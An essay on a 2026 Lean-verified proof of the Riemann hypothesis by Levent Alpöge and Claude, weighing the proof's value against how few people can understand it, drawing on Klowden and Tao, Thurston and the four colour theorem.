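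For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The hypothesis implies that the standard formula for estimating this count is off by at most about 2.2 trillion, or roughly one prime in eight billion.

Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed it too.

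A mathematician who read one line of Lean a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 140 years to read the original proof and between seven and eight months to read the shorter one. Reading every line isn't the same as understanding the proof, but one person could at least try to understand the version that is 224 times shorter.

People can know that the hypothesis is true without reading the whole proof, as long as they trust Lean's checking program, which is small, and make sure that the statement it checked is the one Riemann meant. Klowden and Tao explain how the statement could be wrong. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If an AI also allowed zero, it could "disprove" the theorem with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the computer would certify the result. This danger is slight for the Riemann hypothesis, because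 its statement takes only a few lines and many people can check it.

Klowden and Tao had foreseen much of this in March, when they wrote that AI might soon give mathematicians great help with deep conjectures. They worried more that such proofs would lack the "smell" by which experienced mathematicians often judge an argument before they check the details. A good proof shows which step matters most and why the obvious approach fails, which helps readers see where else the method might apply. An AI that has learned only to be correct could produce an "odorless" proof that passes every check but teaches its readers little. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that were correct but included redundant and inexplicable steps.

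### Who gains from a proof that few can follow

Some mathematicians benefited as soon as Lean accepted the proof. For decades they had published theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis or a more general version of it, which Alpöge and Claude also proved for an important family of functions. Those theorems no longer need the assumption. For example, in the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler listed 65 numbers that are useful for finding large primes, and he could find no others. Mathematicians had already shown that the generalised hypothesis implies his list is complete, so we now know that it is, even if nobody ever understands the proof.

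Everyone else gets almost no material benefit. Encryption software has to find large primes, often more than 300 digits long. The generalised Riemann hypothesis guarantees that about a million runs of a simple test will identify such a prime with certainty. In practice, a program might run the test 40 times, using a new random number each time. A non-prime then has less than a one in 10²⁴ chance of passing, so the guarantee makes a farmer who uses mobile banking no safer. Slower methods could already give certainty when someone wanted it.

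Klowden and Tao propose that AI applications should remain directly useful to people. On a strict reading of "useful", the proof would hardly qualify, and neither would most of pure mathematics. They avoid this by counting human understanding as a benefit. That is sensible, but it makes the proof's value depend heavily on how many people come to understand it.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields Medallist William Thurston argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only one way to do so. His example was the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked far more cases than a person could. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof, and Thurston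 thought this was less because they doubted the result than because they wanted to know why it was true.

Thurston had also seen how correct proofs could damage a field. As a young man he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years most people had left the subject. Some people told him that advisers were warning students away because he was "cleaning out" the field. His papers relied on ideas that few readers shared, so although the subject had gained theorems, fewer people could use them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent years lecturing, circulating notes and training students, and many other mathematicians then built on his work.

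An AI can publish far faster than the young Thurston did. Klowden and Tao warn of a flood of papers whose results are new and correct but don't fit into a larger story and teach people little. When each proof took a person months, mathematicians naturally worked on questions that somebody cared about. If AI makes proofs quick to produce, people will have to decide much more deliberately which ones deserve attention. Students could also lose out if AI does the exercises that would have built their intuition.

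The same person can both gain and lose. Suppose an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis after a number theorist has worked on it for thirty years. On a desire theory, she gains because she wanted to know whether it was true, but loses because she also wanted to be the one to prove it. On a hedonist view, whether she is better off depends on how she feels in the following years. A perfectionist would ask whether she still has difficult work to do.

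Klowden and Tao take some comfort from chess, which is thriving even though no grandmaster has been able to beat the best programs for decades. Players use the programs to train and to revisit old theories. However, chess players compete against one another, so they can still win titles when machines are stronger, but once a machine has proved a famous conjecture, no mathematician can be the first to prove it. The comparison works better for people who enjoy mathematics as an activity than for those who hope to discover something new.

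More hopefully, Klowden and Tao expect that readers will be able to ask an AI to fill in gaps in published proofs. Proofs often skip steps with phrases such as "by standard arguments", which saves experts time but makes the proofs harder for everyone else to follow. The AI would explain the missing steps in ordinary language and provide a version that a computer can check. A student could ask for more detail than a professor would. If this works well, AI could give more people access to advanced mathematics than human authors ever have, including people at universities with no specialist in the field. They would still need good AI systems, and Klowden and Tao worry that the best ones will go mainly to wealthy or well-connected research groups. They suggest developing smaller models for particular subjects and a large publicly funded one.

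A version of Moore's test can separate the value of a proof from the value of understanding it. Suppose Claude had written all 17 million lines on a sealed computer, which melted in the sun before anyone learned of them. Suppose a second computer held 17 million lines of random symbols and melted the same way. If the first seems no better than the second, then the proof's value lies in what it lets someone know, use or enjoy. The claim that intelligence is good in itself implies that something valuable happened inside the first computer.

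Most mathematicians would at least want to open the file. Thurston's experience suggests that they should also work hard to explain its contents, though universities tend to reward new theorems more than clear accounts of old ones. For the Riemann hypothesis, the most useful next step may be a proof of a few dozen pages that a graduate student could follow, whether a person or an AI writes it.
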